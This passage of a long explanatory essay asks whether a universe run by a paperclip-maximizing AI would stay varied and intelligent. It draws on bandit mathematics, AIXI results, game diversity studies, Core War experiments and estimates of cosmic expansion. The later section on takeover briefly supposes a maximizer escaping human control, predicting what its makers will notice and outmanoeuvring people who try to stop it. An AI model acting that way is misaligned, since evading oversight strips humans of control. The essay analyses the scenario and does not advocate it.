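Christiano regards the search for a good successor as a Plan B, in case aligning AI proves too hard. He thought very little work had gone into it, even compared with alignment, and that it might be much easier or much harder than alignment. In 2018, his best guess for the highest-impact question in moral philosophy was "which AIs are good successors?" Most questions in moral philosophy can wait until people have built an aligned AI, but this one is useful only if somebody answers it beforehand.

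He was also a bit scared of the topic because it seems to let people hope for the best without real justification. He argued that people get to build AI only once, so nothing would correct their hopes in time.

In his later interview with Patel, he sounded more cautious about handing over. He didn't want to give the world to "some random AI" shaped by web text and by what made money, and he thought that neither he nor a single AI company should decide that for humanity. He doubted he would be happy with a handover even in a hundred years. He said that most of the goodness of humans comes from the chance to think for a long time and keep improving. He liked today's humans more than those of 500 years ago, and liked those more than the humans of 5,000 years before that.

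A later piece in Forethought's newsletter is more favorable to the idea. It argues that people should worry mainly about the wrong kind of handoff, and that the future to aim for is a kind of handoff too. The candidates it considers include AIs that do careful philosophy. An AI that kept reflecting and was willing to change course would preserve some of what Christiano values in human deliberation, although humans would no longer have the final say.

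Christiano had already concluded in the 2018 essay that people should strongly prefer an aligned AI, even if they knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With an aligned AI in charge, they could take as long as they liked to work out what they wanted and still hand the universe to someone else at the end.

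## Whether an ideal optimizer keeps exploring

Tyler and Taylor expect a paperclip maximizer to keep trying new things, because any capable agent benefits from doing so. Yudkowsky thinks the wish for steady novelty is a human taste that a maximizer would lack. Part of this disagreement is mathematical. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have studied for decades how long an agent that only wants good results should keep trying alternatives. Their results mostly support Yudkowsky when the world stays the same, and give Tyler more support when it keeps changing.

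### Search first, then repetition

Yudkowsky made his prediction in a 2009 essay that praised boredom. He grouped boredom with sympathy and consciousness as qualities without which the future would lose most of its expected value.

He expected a paperclip maximizer to divide its resources between looking for better methods and using the best ones it had. At every point it would use the most efficient method it knew, "over and over and over again". Early on, it would put a lot of resources into research, because it could use a better method for the rest of time. As research turned up smaller and smaller improvements, it would think less and make more paperclips. He also doubted that it would explore mainly by trial and error, since abstract reasoning could find the same improvements with fewer resources.

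He imagined aliens without our kind of boredom who spend their lives playing the best level of the best video game they have found, and leave the search for a better game to machines that feel nothing. Their civilization would still explore, but nobody in it would live a varied life.

In a 2011 interview he made a stronger claim about the ideal Bayesian decision maker, an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and always takes the action with the highest expected value. He said such agents would converge on one solution to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and that this solution leads to a future people would find boring and worthless. Tyler complained that he gave no references and hardly any argument.

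### A choice between two slot machines

The usual model of the trade-off is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, each with a fixed but unknown probability of paying out. The gambler learns these probabilities by playing, but every pull on a worse machine could have gone to a better one.

Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another pays out 50%. Each pull on the worse machine loses a tenth of a payout on average. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved how small the total loss from such pulls can get in the long run, in work that *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) describes as seminal. Their result covers any strategy that does well whatever the true probabilities are. Without that condition the minimum would be zero, since a gambler who only ever played one machine might happen to have picked the better one.

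For two machines, the minimum number of pulls on the worse one in a long game of *T* pulls is roughly

ln *T* / *D*, where *D* = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

*D* measures how much evidence an average pull on the worse machine gives the gambler. Each pull lowers the odds that this machine pays as often as the other by about 2%. Wrongly giving up on a machine could cost the gambler something on nearly every one of the *T* pulls, so the odds of a mistake need to fall to about one in *T*. When *T* is a million, that takes about 677 pulls on the worse machine.

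| Length of the game | Pulls on the worse machine | Share of all pulls |
|---|---|---|
| A million | 677 | 1 in 1,500 |
| A billion | 1,015 | 1 in 985,000 |
| A trillion | 1,354 | 1 in 739 million |

Making the game ten times as long adds only about 113 pulls on the worse machine. The gambler never stops exploring, but the share of the game spent exploring falls towards zero as the game gets longer. Tyler is therefore right that an efficient agent keeps some tendency to explore, and Yudkowsky is right about how it spends nearly all its time.

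The bound is asymptotic. It describes what happens as *T* grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a good strategy will pull the worse machine 677 times in any particular game of a million pulls.

A paperclip maximizer might explore even less than this gambler, because it could experiment on a small scale first. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* distinguishes the gambler's problem from experiments that aim to identify the best treatment quickly, with high probability, and then give it to a whole population. A maximizer that tested its probes near home and then sent copies to every galaxy would be running an experiment of this latter kind, and it would stop experimenting once it was confident enough.

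### Agents that stop altogether

Lai and Robbins considered strategies that do well whatever the truth turns out to be. An ideal Bayesian agent instead tries to do as well as possible on average according to its own beliefs. If it discounts the future, valuing later rewards less than earlier ones, it may have good reason never to try an option that is in fact better.

Suppose an agent has a familiar option that pays 0.6 every round. It thinks an untried option has a 10% chance of paying 1 every round, and otherwise pays nothing. One try would reveal which. The agent counts each round's reward as worth 90% of the same reward a round earlier, so staying with the familiar option forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it tries the new option, it has a 10% chance of a future worth 10, and a 90% chance of losing one round and then going back, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The try is therefore worth

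0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.86,

which is slightly less than 6. The agent stays where it is, learns nothing about the new option, and so has no reason to reconsider later. In one case out of ten it gives up 0.4 a round forever. A more patient agent, which discounted by 1% a round instead of 10%, would value the try at about 63.5 and staying at 60, so it would try.

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild found that a shop with the best possible pricing policy might never learn what its customers were willing to pay, according to the summary in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010). He assumed that the shop could choose among a limited set of prices. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that the same can happen when the shop can charge any price in a range.

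Harrison and colleagues show that a shop that always charges whatever price looks best for the next customer can get stuck at the wrong price. In their example, the share of customers who buy at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*, and the shop doesn't know which. At a price of 1, half the customers buy in both cases, so the shop can't learn which case it is in from sales at that price. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. A shop that stays at 1 therefore loses 8% of the revenue it could have had in the first case, or 6% in the second.

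They also show that small changes to the shop's policy fix the problem. The changes keep the shop away from uninformative prices, and its total expected loss then stays below a fixed amount however many customers arrive. In a problem this simple, an agent can learn everything it needs with limited loss and then exploit what it has learned.

Computer scientists have studied the same question in a much more general setting with AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives some initial probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, updates on what it sees, and maximizes expected discounted reward. No real computer could run it exactly. Hutter conjectured that it would eventually act optimally, on average, in any such environment, but Laurent Orseau proved him wrong in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*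 (2011), the key idea in Orseau's proof was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, because people usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an extreme case in which AIXI starts with a strong belief that if it ever departs from some fixed routine, it will go to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. While the agent follows the routine, this belief makes the same predictions as its ordinary beliefs, so no observation counts against it. If the agent considers the hell belief ten times as likely as everything else it believes, it expects a reward of only 1/11 per round from leaving, even if leaving would otherwise bring the maximum reward of 1 every round. It will therefore keep to any routine that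 it expects to yield noticeably more than that. In a bandit problem, an agent with this kind of belief can stay forever on any machine that sometimes gives a reward.

Leike and Hutter chose these beliefs to make the agent fail and consider them unnatural, so their result doesn't predict what a real AI would do. They also note that a Bayesian policy does come to act optimally if the agent can always recover from its mistakes and looks further and further ahead as time passes. Still, their examples show that ideal reasoning by itself doesn't guarantee lasting exploration.

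Engineers could add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it seems, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another remedy, BayesExp, which requires the agent to knowingly take actions that are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A paperclip maximizer would have little reason to add either remedy to itself, because it already believes its current policy will produce the most paperclips.

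How far these results apply to a paperclip maximizer depends on its patience. By Yudkowsky's definition, it doesn't discount the future at all, so it would try many long shots that an impatient agent would skip. But its time and matter are limited, and a discovery becomes less useful as they run out.

### When the world keeps changing

The probabilities in the ordinary bandit problem never change, so what the gambler learned a billion pulls ago is still true. If they can change, old knowledge can go out of date and the gambler has to keep checking.

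Suppose machine A always pays out 60% of the time. Machine B switches between 50% and 70%, and stays at each level for a million pulls on average. While B is at 70%, the agent plays B, so it will notice when B gets worse. While B is at 50%, the agent plays A and can't see when B improves, so it has to test B now and then.

A test of 200 pulls is enough to tell 50% from 70% fairly reliably, and costs 200 × 0.1 = 20 payouts. Testing too often wastes payouts on a bad machine, while testing too rarely means missing out on a good one. If the agent tests every *n* pulls, it will discover an improvement about *n*/2 pulls late on average, at a cost of 0.1 payouts a pull. Its average loss per pull is then about

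20/*n* + (1/1,000,000) × 0.1 × *n*/2,

which is smallest when *n* is 20,000. The agent should therefore spend about 1% of its pulls on tests whenever B is at the lower level, or about 0.5% overall, and this share never falls. In a trillion pulls it would make about 5 billion test pulls, compared with 1,354 in the unchanging game.

This is the best mathematical support for Tyler's view, but how often the agent explores depends on how often its environment changes. If B changed a hundred times less often, the agent would test it a tenth as often. A maximizer also has some control over how much its surroundings change, and would often do better to make them predictable than to keep checking on them. It couldn't simply engineer away the changes caused by rivals, though.

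Steady exploration also need not be varied. The agent in the example runs the same test on the same machine every 20,000 pulls until the game ends, which is more like a maintenance inspection than curiosity.

### When there are too many options to try

A gambler with two machines soon runs out of things to learn, but an engineer can choose among more designs than anyone could ever test. In the Lai–Robbins bound, each inferior option adds its own minimum number of pulls. With a thousand machines that pay out 50% of the time, the total spent on inferior machines in a trillion pulls would rise from 1,354 to about 1.35 million. With a billion such machines, the formula gives more pulls than the game contains, which suggests that no strategy could test them all properly.

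An agent in this position doesn't have to find the very best option. It can stop when the next improvement is likely to cost more than it is worth. Suppose each new design has a quality anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent plans to make a trillion units with the best design it finds. Testing a design costs as much as one perfect unit is worth. If the best design so far falls short of perfection by *s*, the next one has a probability *s* of beating it, and would beat it by *s*/2 on average. Another test is worthwhile only while

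1,000,000,000,000 × *s*²/2 > 1.

The agent stops when *s* is about 1.4 millionths, which takes around 700,000 tests on average. That is a lot of research, but it uses the equivalent of less than a millionth of what the agent later produces. If the agent planned to make a hundred times as many units, it would test only ten times as many designs.

An endless supply of designs is therefore not enough to keep an agent searching. This result depends on a limit to how good a design can be. If the agent always had a fair chance of finding something vastly better, it could keep searching for much longer. Paperclip-making seems to have such a limit, because a given mass of metal makes only so many paperclips, but it is less obvious that strategy does.

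### Agents that want knowledge

Some agents would keep exploring because learning is their final goal. Orseau has defined several of these *knowledge-seeking agents*. One reason to study them, according to *AIXIjs* (2017), is that they don't need an arbitrary external reward. What counts as knowledge is objective once the agent's initial beliefs and the possible worlds it considers are fixed.

Whether an optimizer keeps exploring depends a lot on the details of its goal. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes three versions, two of which reward the agent for observations it considered improbable. These work well when the world is deterministic. In a world with real randomness, such an agent could flip a fair coin forever, because each result has a probability of only a half and so always earns the same reward. The third version rewards changes in the agent's beliefs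 about the world, so once the agent knows that the coin is fair, it learns nothing from further flips and moves on.

A knowledge-seeking agent shows that a simple goal can produce a lot of exploration. It doesn't show that a paperclip maximizer would explore as much, since the maximizer's goal isn't knowledge. Even the knowledge-seeker might disappoint Taylor, because its goal gives it no reason to prefer a deep theorem to the exact position of every grain of sand on a beach. It would also run out of things to learn if its world were simple enough to understand completely.

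### Boredom in machines, and Lévy flights

Tyler's claim that boredom is useful has some experimental support. In *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) built simulated agents that learn to predict the results of their own actions. They argue that an agent that simply seeks informative outcomes will keep pursuing the same few, so they added a form of boredom, which makes an outcome less valuable as the agent gets better at predicting it. They compare this to a child playing fetch with a dog. Once the dog can predict a throw, the child has to invent another to keep the game interesting.

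The agents with boredom consistently built better models of their surroundings than other curious or exploring agents. But building models was the whole purpose of the experiment, so the result supports boredom as a tool for learning and doesn't show how much learning a maximizer would pursue. Boredom here is also only a falling number in a program, with no suggestion that the agent finds anything tedious.

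Zoellner's argument that a superintelligence would have "better boredom" relies on the claim that Lévy flights, random paths that combine many short moves with an occasional very long one, are the mathematically optimal way to explore. That is true only under particular conditions. The classic result concerns a searcher with no memory or map, looking for sparse targets that it can revisit, and physicists have since disputed whether it carries over from one dimension to two or three. A superintelligence would have an excellent memory and very good maps, so it would rarely need to search at random. Even where a Lévy flight is the best way to search, that has no bearing on how long to search.

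### Why people want something new

Yudkowsky doesn't think people want novelty in everything. Nobody minds that every breath is much like the last, or that the laws of physics are the same every day. He also thinks it would be a mistake to get bored with very general activities, such as learning from evidence. His example is a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it gains access to its own code and sees the same few subroutines running again and again. In his view, people should seek novelty at the levels in between, where there is something new to learn.

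A commenter suspected that this was Yudkowsky's own idea of boredom rather than a general human one, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way for years. Another replied that such lives are less repetitive than they look, because these people don't eat the same meal every day or watch the same film on every trip to the cinema. A third pointed to players who enjoy thousands of rounds of Mario Kart. People's appetite for novelty varies, and a future that satisfied Yudkowsky might contain more of it than many people would like.

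It still differs from efficient exploration. In all the bandit models, the value of trying something new depends on how much time is left to use the result. A visitor who explored efficiently would try several restaurants in the first week of a long stay, settle on a favourite, and eat there on the last night. Many people would instead choose somewhere new that night, even if they expected the food to be a little worse.

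## Whether competition and perfect play keep behaviour varied

Unlike a gambler choosing among slot machines in a bandit problem, a paperclip maximizer might face opponents that fight back, such as aliens or rogue copies of its own probes. Even an efficient agent keeps exploring when its surroundings keep changing, so opponents who keep inventing new methods could keep the maximizer inventive too. But they might run out of new methods, or find that a very simple one wins.

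### Speedruns and undecidable problems

In 2022, Logan Zoellner claimed that nearly any AI able to colonize the universe would be interesting. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, replied that play gets simpler as players get very good. He argued that beginners have few coherent strategies and middling players have many, but players near perfection are left with only the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. A game can have several equilibria, but he thought players would never learn many of them, because a player who has found one doesn't need another.

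Zoellner expected a maximizer to look more like a tool-assisted speedrun of Mario than like perfect Go. Zoellner enjoys watching these runs, in which people use software to plan every button press and finish the game as fast as possible. Gwern replied that in many of them the character twitches on the spot for half a minute and then jumps to the victory screen. Elden Ring, a game meant to challenge experts for hours, could already be beaten in under seven minutes by running through a few doors and twitching. Studios keep their games varied by patching out such tricks, but nobody would patch the laws of physics to remove a paperclip maximizer's shortcuts.

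Gwern granted that working out a speedrun can be fascinating, but only once, after which the maximizer would repeat the result quadrillions of times. This is a serious problem for Zoellner's claim that the interesting problems never run out, but less of one for Taylor, who only needs the process of working it out to be more interesting than human history so far.

Gwern was also unpersuaded by Zoellner's appeal to undecidable problems, the best known of which is determining whether any given computer program will ever stop. He pointed out that undecidability rarely matters in practice, because an agent faces particular cases and can often avoid the hard ones. A programmer who needs a program to stop can write one that repeats each step at most a thousand times. Undecidability may well prevent a maximizer from ever proving that it has the best possible factory, but it would still stop looking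 for a better one once the search was no longer worthwhile.

Zoellner then suggested sorting games by whether perfect play is interesting. He classed tic-tac-toe and checkers as boring and the Busy Beaver game as interesting. In Busy Beaver, players look for the program of a given size that runs longest before stopping. No procedure finds the winner for every size, so there is always a harder round to play. He guessed that Go is boring, like checkers, but wondered whether perfect Go might mix infinitely many strategies, each with a smaller probability than the last. It wouldn't need to if the rules forbid repeated positions, because Go is then finite and both players can see the whole position. Every game of that kind has a best strategy that involves no randomness.

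Perfect play can require random choices in games where players move at the same time or hide information. In rock-paper-scissors, the perfect strategy is to pick randomly, giving each option a one-third chance. The player's moves stay unpredictable, but choosing them takes no thought because the player can roll a die.

### The shape of real games

Researchers at DeepMind have tested the idea that strategies are most diverse at middling skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) represents a game as a shape whose height is skill and whose width at each height is how much strategies at that skill level beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers predicted that the games people enjoy would be wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

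The researchers generated about 1,000 programs per game for games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. Some programs searched further ahead than others, some differed only in their random choices, and some tried to lose. The researchers scored every program against every other. They found a mix of programs that none of the rest could beat on average, set aside the programs in that mix as the top group, and repeated the process with the rest. A group of one means that a single program dominates everything below it, while a large group contains many styles, none of which beats all the others.

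All nine real games they examined had the predicted shape, with the largest groups at medium skill. Records of human play also fit this shape. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found that rock-paper-scissors cycles were most common in the middle of the rating scale.

This is good but limited evidence for Gwern's picture. Some variety survived among the strongest programs even in 3×3 Go. A game's fixed rules also restrict what players can discover, whereas engineers at war can keep inventing weapons for as long as physics allows new ones.

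The game of Blotto was an exception. In it, two commanders each divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more soldiers to a field wins it. The groups kept getting larger as skill rose, because an expert has to mix more plans to stay unpredictable. Czarnecki and colleagues don't count this against their hypothesis, since Blotto exists to study game theory and hardly anyone plays it for fun. But a maximizer's wars needn't resemble the games people enjoy. Defending a thousand stars against an enemy who could strike any of them seems closer to Blotto than to Go.

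Even so, most of the variety in Blotto comes from rearranging the same numbers. A commander who has chosen ten different numbers of soldiers for ten fields can assign them in 3,628,800 ways, and picking one at random takes no more thought than shuffling cards.

In general, the number of strategies in a game is a poor guide to how interesting they are. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In their construction, players use their opening moves as a code to identify themselves, then win or lose on purpose depending on their opponent. Nobody would play like this, and these strategies would be very weak against ordinary opponents.

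### Perfect endgames and inventive humans

Chess endgames show what perfect play looks like when nobody has to guess. Programmers start from every possible checkmate with a handful of pieces and work backwards to find the result and the best move in every position with those pieces. One of the resulting databases contains a 262-move forced win by a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé found it eerie to play through and thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than a beginner.

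Gwern sees these endgames as a sign that the ideas people love in chess vanish from perfect play. That seems right, but a sequence of 262 baffling moves is not monotonous, so the databases are better evidence that perfect play can be meaningless to humans than that it is simple. They also show that playing perfectly can require no thought during the game, since all the work goes into building the database and a player then only has to look up each move.

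Full games of chess have become more uniform at the highest level. The best programs nearly always draw with each other from the standard starting position, so organizers of computer tournaments now start them from positions that favour one side to get decisive games. Like studios that patch video games, the organizers have to intervene to keep play interesting.

Human Go players might seem to be a counterexample. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, which involved generating 58 billion alternative game patterns for comparison. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, they report that human decisions may have improved after programs such as AlphaGo appeared, and that the improvement came with more moves that nobody had played before.

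So getting better made people more inventive, at least for a while. But these professionals were still weaker than the programs and perhaps far from perfect, so they could have been in the wide part of the spinning top. A move can also be new without adding much variety. If every professional copies the same new opening from a program, the players become more alike. Some copying does seem to have happened. The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a study of nearly 750,000 moves, which found that players made better decisions when they used strategies a program had suggested.

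### Would the probes evolve?

A paperclip maximizer that spreads through space has to make an enormous number of probes by copying. Venkat Arun, who takes life on Earth as his precedent, thinks natural selection would take over if no central authority kept the probes to their task. One machine might put slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into paperclips, while another might save metal by making smaller paperclips. The machines that copied themselves fastest would dominate, and making paperclips might survive only as a useless behaviour. Even under a central controller, Arun expects some parts to go rogue, as cells do in cancer, and to survive wherever eliminating them would take more resources than tolerating them.

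Something similar happens in Zoellner's short story *The Last Paperclip*. An AI told to make paperclips spreads across the universe, and its distant parts start to disagree about the best probe design, sometimes to the point of something like religious war. When the metal runs out, the probes turn one another into paperclips. If two meet and there is no other reason to prefer either, the one that has made more paperclips survives. A reader thought it obvious that probes which cared more about survival than about paperclips would murder the rest and begin a new cycle of life. The story's rule would reward good paperclip makers if the probes were honest, but each reports its own total, so one that lied would do very well.

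Gwern replied to the reader that evolution needs more than copying. Copies must inherit differences that affect how many further copies each one makes, and there must be enough generations. Without the right conditions, a population can stop changing, build up harmful errors until it dies out, or cycle through the same states forever.

The expansion itself would take few generations. If a maximizer wanted a probe at each of 10²² stars and the number of probes doubled each generation, it would need about 73 generations, a number that the gut bacterium *E. coli* can go through in a day. If each probe built a thousand others, eight generations would be enough.

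If one probe in a million had a mutation that let it leave 1% more descendants per generation than the others, these mutants would make up only about two in a million after 73 generations. They would take nearly 1,400 generations to reach half the population. A mutation that doubled the number of descendants would reach half in only 20 generations, so a maximizer would still have to guard against large changes. It would also have to guard against small ones if probes kept replacing themselves after the expansion. With a new generation every million years, 1,400 generations would take 1.4 billion years, which is short compared with the trillions of years that some stars will burn.

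The maximizer could also stop most mutations from being passed on. Gwern suggests cryptographic signatures, which let a new probe check that its blueprint matches an approved original. A typical check reduces the blueprint to a 256-bit code. A random error has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving this code unchanged, so even a universe full of probes would be unlikely ever to pass on an undetected error.

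That covers errors in copying the blueprint, but the checking equipment could break, and a probe might have good reasons to redesign itself. In Zoellner's story, the probes that reach a dying galaxy find most of their methods useless and have to rebuild themselves for the cold and dark. A maximizer could try to let its probes redesign everything except their goal. Success would depend on whether the goal is stored in one place, where a signature can protect it, or is spread through everything the probe has learned.

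A maximizer that understood evolution would therefore have a reason to prevent it and some of the means to do so. Arun's scenario is more plausible if the maximizer loses control early, or if its probes have to be so adaptable that it can't keep their goals fixed.

### Tierra and Core War

If selection did take hold, it might not favour intelligence. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. He started it with a single program of 80 instructions. Mutation soon produced parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites.

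The ecology became more complicated, but the programs that copied themselves best became simpler. The smallest program that could reproduce without help had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for Ray's original program. Whether this counts as rich depends on whether one considers the whole community or only its most successful members.

Gwern uses Tierra and a related game called Core War to argue that simple, fast replicators and attackers tend to win when resources are limited. He says intelligence uses a lot of resources and gains enough to make up for them only in a few niches. When researchers evolve clever agents in a simulation, the agents' brains usually run outside the simulated world, so thinking uses none of the agents' resources. If simulated football players had to use their own resources to think, he doubts that they would develop anything more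 complex than the simplest statistical models.

In Core War, people write small programs called warriors that compete in a shared memory, usually of 8,000 cells. Each warrior is written to make the others crash so that it is the last one running. Some scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some copy themselves as fast as they can, and some search for opponents before attacking.

In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a language model to evolve warriors. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In each round the model proposed changes to existing warriors, and the researchers kept the versions that did best against the winners of all earlier rounds. They repeated the whole process 96 times from different starting warriors.

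At first the researchers evolved each warrior to beat one fixed opponent. Of 294 warriors written by humans, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one of the evolved warriors. But the evolved warriors were specialists, and the average one beat or drew with only 27.9% of the human warriors. When the researchers added a growing list of past winners as opponents, the evolved warriors became better all-rounders, and one beat about 80% of the human warriors.

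The separate runs partly converged in behaviour but not at all in code. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by how well it did against each of 317 human-written opponents. On this measure, warriors from different runs became more alike over the rounds, but the trend was weak. It showed up only in the average over many runs, and on the researchers' best fit, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

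Rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, also became rarer. They often appeared in later rounds when each warrior had to beat only the latest winner, but warriors that had to beat the past ten winners formed 77% fewer of them. A maximizer that remembered its past battles perfectly might likewise rarely lose to the same strategy twice, which would remove one source of endless change.

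These results support Gwern on behaviour, though less decisively than his own examples suggest. The warriors that did best on average used little of the memory and split into many processes at once, so an enemy had to stop them all, which makes them closer to a swarm than to a mastermind. But the search method deliberately preserved different kinds of warrior, and results got worse when the researchers removed it, so variety helped find good warriors even as the winners became more alike. The language model's thinking also happened outside the game and used none of the warriors' resources, and Gwern complains about intelligence supplied in this way. A maximizer could similarly design simple probes at home with great care.

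Arun's comparison with life on Earth is a useful corrective because some animals evolved large brains despite the energy they require. But this took about four billion years, and bacteria still vastly outnumber animals. We could also only find ourselves on a planet where it happened, so our existence is weak evidence of how often it does.

### Rivals from elsewhere

Apart from undecidable problems, Zoellner's case for lasting intelligence depends on rivals that hold most of the space the maximizer could reach. In his story the rival is an AI that serves humanity, and their war never ends. Zoellner said he had cheated by giving this rival a head start, so that it could flee forever at 99% of the speed of light. Gwern doubted such a standoff would last. He expected one side to reach perfection almost at once and then spend trillions of years making paperclips.

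Real rivals would more likely be aliens. In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues estimated how common expanding civilizations are, starting, as Soares does, from humanity's apparently early arrival. They concluded that such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. By their estimate, each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and ours could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

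If this is right, a maximizer from Earth would meet Zoellner's condition, because others would take most of the billions of galaxies it could otherwise have reached. But the estimate is fragile, because Hanson's team had to infer the abundance and speed of aliens from one inhabited planet and the fact that astronomers haven't seen any aliens.

Even with rivals on every side, most of the maximizer's territory would be far from them. Suppose, very roughly, that its galaxies form an evenly spaced cube. About 12% of them would lie in the outermost layer if it held 100,000 galaxies, and about 2% if it held 30 million. There could therefore be intelligence near the border without intelligence everywhere, though the interior might need some of its own to guard finished territory.

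There may be more room for varied thought before contact than during the war itself. The maximizer would have hundreds of millions of years to prepare for opponents it knew nothing about, and it couldn't settle on one best plan without considering many kinds of mind and technology. Taylor's suggestion that it would play games to get ready for aliens makes most sense for this period. Once the two sides met, they could study each other directly. If both had already reached the limits of physics, they might have few surprises left and settle into a dull stalemate, or agree on a border and stop fighting.

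### When cleverness pays

Whether selection or a designer would favour clever probes depends on how much the cleverness slows their copying. Suppose simple probes can double their numbers every 10 years, while clever ones take 20 because each must also build a large computer. After 20 years, one simple probe has become four and one clever probe has become two. Even if the clever probes avoid every danger, they outnumber the simple ones only if more than half of the simple ones have been destroyed. Where there are few dangers, the simple probes easily outnumber the clever ones.

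Danger would change this only if it were both common and hard to anticipate. If the same hazard turned up everywhere, the maximizer could work out a defence once and build it into every probe, as an endgame database stores the results of a long search. Stored defences would become unreliable if hazards varied from place to place or an enemy kept adapting. A probe 100 million light-years from home would wait 200 million years for the answer to a question, so it would have to solve unfamiliar problems itself. Zoellner gives this as the reason the probes in his story can't be much less intelligent than people.

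The future would therefore be richest in intelligence if many rivals of similar strength kept finding new technology, and none could win outright or trust the others to keep the peace. Local conditions would also have to differ enough to need different solutions, and thinking would have to take few resources compared with copying. A single winner in a mostly empty universe, with reliable copying and technology that had stopped improving, would have the least use for variety. If that winner also lost control of its probes, simple replicators would do best, because copying speed would then matter more than anything the probes could think of.

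## How much thinking remains once expansion is done

A maximizer with reliable probes and no serious rivals has little reason to keep its thinking varied, but it may still think a great deal. How much it thinks depends partly on what it is doing at the time. Escaping human control, designing a spacecraft and guarding finished paperclips take very different amounts of thought.

### Takeover and research

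During the takeover, most of the maximizer's problems involve people. It has to predict what its makers will notice, get money and equipment, and outmanoeuvre anyone who tries to stop it. This would probably be its most humanlike thinking, but it would have only Earth's computers to do it on. Once nobody can resist, its knowledge of human politics is of little use except as a hint about how aliens might behave.

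The research that follows could be enormously valuable. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) examines how easily a civilization could colonize other galaxies with technology that known physics allows. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away ever faster, so slow probes never reach most of them.

| Launch speed, as a share of the speed of light | Galaxies within reach |
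|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million |
| 80% | 762 million |
| 99% | 4.13 billion |

Raising the speed from 80% to 99% of light speed adds about 3.4 billion galaxies. If each year of delay puts a billionth of the galaxies out of reach, spending a thousand years on research to enable the faster launch would lose about 4,000 galaxies and gain 3.4 billion.

The maximizer would also have plenty of energy to think with. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and generators around the Sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each new batch of generators powers more mining. On their assumptions, dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years.

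If the swarm captured a third of the Sun's output, it could power about 6 × 10²⁴ human brains at 20 watts each. In one year, those brains would do about ten billion times as much thinking as 580 million people living for a million years, our earlier stand-in for human history. Taylor's claim that a maximizer would surpass history so far therefore doesn't depend on what happens in other galaxies. The research phase in our own solar system might be enough, provided that the thinking has any value.

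### Launching the probes

Expansion takes little effort. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They based this figure on a comparison with living things, such as an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree. The probe's knowledge would add little weight, since a gram of diamond could in principle store about 20 times all the data people had accumulated when the estimate was made.

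At 99% of the speed of light, a collision with a speck of dust could destroy a probe, so "Eternity in Six Hours" allows for 40 probes per galaxy, or 165 billion in total. Launching them all, and making the antimatter they need for braking, would take the swarm a little over two hours. The six hours in the title are for slower probes with fusion rockets, which are much heavier and so need more energy. If the self-copying part weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the slowest launch in the paper would take 11,400 years, which is still short by cosmic standards.

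The probes would be inert for most of the journey, which could last billions of years. On arrival, each would build a swarm around a star and launch more probes across its new galaxy. Two or three generations of copying would be enough to reach nearly every star. The journey between galaxies, the longest part of the expansion, could therefore involve almost no thought except in the galaxies the maximizer already held.

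These figures are estimates for machines that nobody has built, and the galaxy count includes only bright ones. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the details. Even if the launch took a million times as much energy, it would use less than a thousand years of the Sun's output.

### Turning galaxies into paperclips

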